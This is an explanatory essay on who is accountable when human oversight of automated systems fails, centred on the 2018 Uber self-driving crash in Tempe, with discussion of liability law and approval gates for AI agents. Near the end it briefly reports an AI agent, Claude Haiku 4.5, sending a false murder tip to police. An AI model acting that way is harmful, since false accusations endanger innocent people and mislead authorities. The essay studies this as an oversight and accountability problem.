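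Langer and colleagues explain that testing for legal compliance is even harder because experiments need time and specialist staff, and a result from a hospital may not apply to a bank. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat the experiments after every software update or change of personnel. As one compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the answers are unclear.

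Even a well-funded experiment needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. An auditor can easily plant a refusal based on the wrong income, but planting an unfair one is harder because fairness has several definitions and no decision can satisfy them all. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

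## Who is accountable when oversight fails?

After an accident, the question "who is responsible?" can have four meanings:

- Who caused the harm, by doing or neglecting something that made a difference?
- Who is to blame, in the sense of deserving criticism? This normally requires that the person could have known better and acted differently.
- Who is liable, so that the law makes them pay or punishes them?
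- Who is accountable, in the narrow sense of having to explain what happened?

The person who causes an oversight failure may not be the one who pays for it or deserves the blame. A technician at Knight Capital helped to cause the firm's 2012 trading loss by not copying new code to one of its eight servers, but Knight paid the $12 million settlement. Whether the technician was also to blame depends on the time, training and checks that Knight provided.

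Legal standards of accountability differ. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that some forms of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. She was on the loop, meaning her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

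NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at about 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No response |
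| 4.2 to 2.7 | Sometimes a vehicle, sometimes an unknown object, in the next lane | No response |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first standing still, then moving along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The software recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
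| 0.2 | The same | An alert sounded, and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The same | Vasquez turned the wheel |
| 0 | | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crossing, although Uber's operators said they often encountered such pedestrians.

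Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car gave Vasquez no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then it was too late for that, so the software did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo believed that the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

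Uber had also removed a human safeguard, the second employee who rode in each test car until the autumn of 2017 and took notes on its behaviour. After installing a tablet that made note-taking easier, Uber gave that job to the driver too, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

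Vasquez's personal phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

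Vasquez and her lawyers gave other accounts, but in those too she was not watching the road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian*, her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

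The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. In Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, he describes the failures of the software and the driver as "symptoms of a deeper problem".

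The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident but does not assign blame, and US law bars its accident reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

### What happened to Uber and the driver

Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The company never faced criminal charges. Maricopa County prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert work out what the driver would or should have seen.

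In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce her conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

Uber and Vasquez both contributed to the death and had to explain themselves to investigators. Uber paid the family, but only Vasquez received a criminal punishment.

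### Was the driver a moral crumple zone?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The technology and the people who designed and managed it then appear faultless.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was draining the cooling water, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Their mistake made the accident worse, and early headlines blamed human error. But managers had known about the blocked filters that started the sequence, and the designers had left out that indicator.

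Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the operators could not have known about the fault, and because months of inquiries had already traced the accidents to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of them. A moral crumple zone is more likely to form straight after a dramatic accident, before anyone understands the technology.

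That happened in Tempe, where the police chief told a reporter within days of the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Police wrote in records reported in Gizmodo's *Uber Driver in Fatal Tempe Crash May Have Been Watching The Voice* (2018) that the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the driver had paid attention. The NTSB did not publish its full findings about Uber until November 2019.

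The claim that the operator had little control fits Tempe less well. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, Vasquez had a clear view of the danger, and touching the brake or the wheel would have given her control at once. How much control she had over her attention is less clear. The NTSB states that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures and calls her long distraction a typical effect of complacency. But the show started at 9:16 p.m., around the beginning of the trip, so attention fading during the drive cannot explain the distraction. Complacency might explain it if it built up over the 73 times she had completed the route in autonomous mode.

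Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report and the guilty plea, and discusses public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. The later evidence supports part of the argument, since Uber's decisions made the death more likely and no one at Uber faced prosecution for them. Others may therefore have escaped blame. But blame is not a fixed quantity to be shared out, so Uber could deserve much more than it received and Vasquez could still deserve all of hers. Blaming her also did not fully protect Uber, since Arizona's governor suspended its tests and the company later rebuilt its safety programme.

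### The case for blaming the driver

At the sentencing, the prosecutor argued that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. This argument is serious because she had accepted paid work on which other people's lives depended, and had completed three weeks of training, including practice with dummies standing in for pedestrians. She also knew about the ban on phones. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes a poster in Uber's garage that showed a driver looking at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test. If nobody could blame a monitor for ignoring the road, careless monitors would have less reason to watch it.

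Uber had also assigned its drivers to take notes, so "one job" was not quite accurate. This does not excuse Vasquez, because she was not taking notes before the crash.

The argument applies to neglect, but not to every failure to notice something, because an employer can fairly require a monitor to put the phone away but not to never lose concentration. Imagine a second safety driver who watches the road for two hours, loses concentration for three seconds and fails to see a pedestrian. The result is the same, but this driver was trying to do the job and failed in a way that vigilance research predicts. The company would be at least as much to blame as in the first case, since it relied on an ability that people do not have.

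### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers worry that nobody will be to blame for what a machine does. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of a machine that learns from experience cannot fully predict or control its behaviour. If people are responsible only for what they can predict and control, some of the machine's actions will fall into a "responsibility gap".

In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could make unexpected choices, its commander could not have foreseen this choice, and punishing the aircraft would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical because no one could fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

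One reply is that a person who chooses to release a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict can be to blame for taking that risk. This argument is strongest when the danger was foreseeable in general terms, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular accident.

People at Uber decided to discard the tracking history, delay the braking and send the driver out alone, so the Tempe crash is not a good example of a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame. It is closer to what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a failure that it is hard to single anyone out. Several of them may meet the conditions for blame, and each can point to the others.

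### Meaningful human control

The main reply to the responsibility gap is to design machines so that it does not arise. Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" for this goal, but did not define it in enough detail for engineers to use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it more fully using a theory from the philosophy of free will. On that theory, people control their actions if the process that leads to them is their own and responds to reasons. For example, a driver on a clear road controls the decision to drive on if they would have stopped for a child.

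From this they derive two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person has to understand what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

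Neither condition requires anyone to press a button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control, because a person may influence only an unimportant part of the process, lack information, or be psychologically unable to respond in time.

Uber's software failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had an overwhelming reason not to hit a pedestrian, but the software could not correctly represent that a pedestrian was crossing, and it delayed its response once it recognised the danger. The system also included a driver, who might have satisfied the condition by paying attention and responding to the same reason. But Uber had little basis for assuming that its drivers were attentive, since it rarely checked.

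The tracing condition is harder to apply. Vasquez had the training to understand her role, so one could trace the death to her. But she did not design the software or decide to remove the second employee. Uber's engineers understood the braking delay, but that does not mean any one of them was responsible for judging the combined effect of the delay, the disabled Volvo brakes and a driver working alone.

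Because the link need only be to "at least one" person, a company could also satisfy the letter of the condition by appointing someone to take the blame. The requirement that this person have real understanding and capacity is meant to prevent that, but companies and courts would have to apply it strictly. The two conditions also do not determine how to divide the blame among several people who meet them.

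### What is the person there to do?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person is for. An online summary of *Humans in the Loop* includes several roles that have little to do with catching mistakes. Applied to a bank that uses software to refuse loans, they might look like this:

| Role | Why the bank employs a loan officer | How the role can go wrong |
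|---|---|---|
| Dignity | So that applicants deal with a person and not just a machine | The officer is polite but cannot change anything |
| Accountability | So that someone can answer for a refusal | The officer absorbs the blame for a faulty score |
| Stand-in | To show that the bank has done something about the risks | The officer has no real power or effect |
| Friction | To slow the process down | Managers set a quota that removes the delay |
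| "Warm body" | To preserve a job | The officer has too little to do to stay skilled |

One person may have several of these roles, and the roles can conflict. An officer whose job is to slow things down cannot also meet a quota of 60 cases a day. An officer who must answer for mistakes needs the power to prevent them; otherwise the officer is just a "liability sponge" for the bank.

Uber's safety driver was there to correct the car's errors and collect notes for Uber's engineers. She also ended up in the accountability role, whether or not Uber intended it. Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers regulate the whole arrangement of person and machine instead of only requiring a person. For a test car, such rules might cover the second employee, the camera checks and the length of a shift.

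### How definitions move responsibility

How a person's role is described affects which failure people look for first. The table applies four descriptions to a driver whose partly automated car hits someone.

| Description of the driver | What seems to have gone wrong | The question it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | The driver allowed a dangerous manoeuvre | Did the car give the driver enough information to refuse? |
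| Monitor | The driver failed to step in | Could anyone have stepped in on time? |
| System element | A part of the system failed, and nothing compensated for it | Did this driver neglect a duty that most drivers would have fulfilled? |
| Outside user | Someone used a working car incorrectly | Did the maker rely on behaviour that it never tested? |

The "outside user" description suits a manufacturer best, and it matches the system boundary that Halligan said companies commonly draw.

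That description is hard to defend for Uber's test cars. The NTSB found that the driver was Uber's primary countermeasure in an emergency, so the company had designed the system with her as a working part. Uber found 18 operators using phones and continued to send drivers out alone. If it had found a defect in 18 sets of brakes within a year, it would have been expected to inspect the others and add a backup.

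A car's level of driving automation can also shift responsibility. An article in Arizona State Law Journal classifies Uber's car as level 3 and raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly. A level 3 user can wait for an alert before taking over, and this car sounded its alert a fifth of a second before impact. Under that classification, Vasquez had almost no chance to respond in time. But Uber's procedures required her to watch the road constantly, with her hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake, so the level alone does not determine her duty to other people on the road.

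### British and European answers

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before an accident happens. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it drives safely and legally without anyone watching it, ready to intervene immediately. Each authorised car has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping it up to that standard. The government can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it must disclose.

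The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, but must still be fit to take over and is responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car issues a "transition demand", the user must take control within a set period, after which the immunity ends. That period must be long enough for the user to take over, and the car must be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond.

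This division is much clearer than the one in Tempe, but it would not have protected Vasquez. Her job was to monitor the car and intervene immediately, so the car was not driving "autonomously" in the Act's sense, and she would have counted as an ordinary driver. The same is true of anyone who supervises a level 2 car, because the Act protects only people who are allowed to stop watching. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

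The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) concerns compensation, not punishment. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software and AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and it refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

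Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective considers how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and the preamble gives a lapse in concentration as an example of foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely entirely on a manual that tells the driver to watch the road at all times. If a defect and another person's carelessness both contribute to an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. In a case like Herzberg's, the driver's carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the family, though the manufacturer might try to recover some of the money from the driver. If the careless driver were the one injured, a court could reduce the driver's compensation.

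The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial loss. If a bank's software wrongly blocked a customer's rent payment, the customer would have to rely on other laws.

US courts can hold a manufacturer partly responsible for how it designed and sold a driver-assistance system, even when the driver neglected the road. In August 2025, a Florida jury considered a 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to find a dropped phone, and the car killed a woman standing beside the road. The jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

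### When the machine is an AI agent

In 2024, after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount for bereaved travellers, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

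These rules prevent a company from using a responsibility gap as a legal defence, but they do not determine how the developer, the company that deploys the agent and the person who uses it should share the liability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US job applicant sued the company whose software had screened applications for many employers. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the software supplier could be liable as the employers' "agent", meaning someone who acts on their behalf in law, and in 2025 allowed other older applicants to join the case.

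If nobody approves an agent's actions, no operator is there to take the blame. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic had to explain it. The result might have been different if a programmer had clicked "approve" on the form after fifty harmless requests. The log would show a human decision, although the programmer might have understood little about it. Chiodo and colleagues warned that after a longer exchange, the log may not show whose contribution led to the harm.

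The distinction between neglect and ordinary human failure also applies here. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers failed to refuse a plainly dangerous command. If most people make the same mistake in the same conditions, that is stronger evidence that the approval gate does not work than that any one of them was careless. A programmer who turned off every safeguard to save time, against company rules, would be closer to Vasquez's position.

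*Humans Outside the Loop*, an article on US liability law, proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, who make the design decisions. It argues that contracts and the distance between developers and the eventual harm make it hard for injured people to recover any compensation under existing law. The proposal would give developers a stronger reason to test whether their approval gates work. It could also give users less reason to read what they approve, so there is a case for keeping them liable when they had the time, information and power to refuse.
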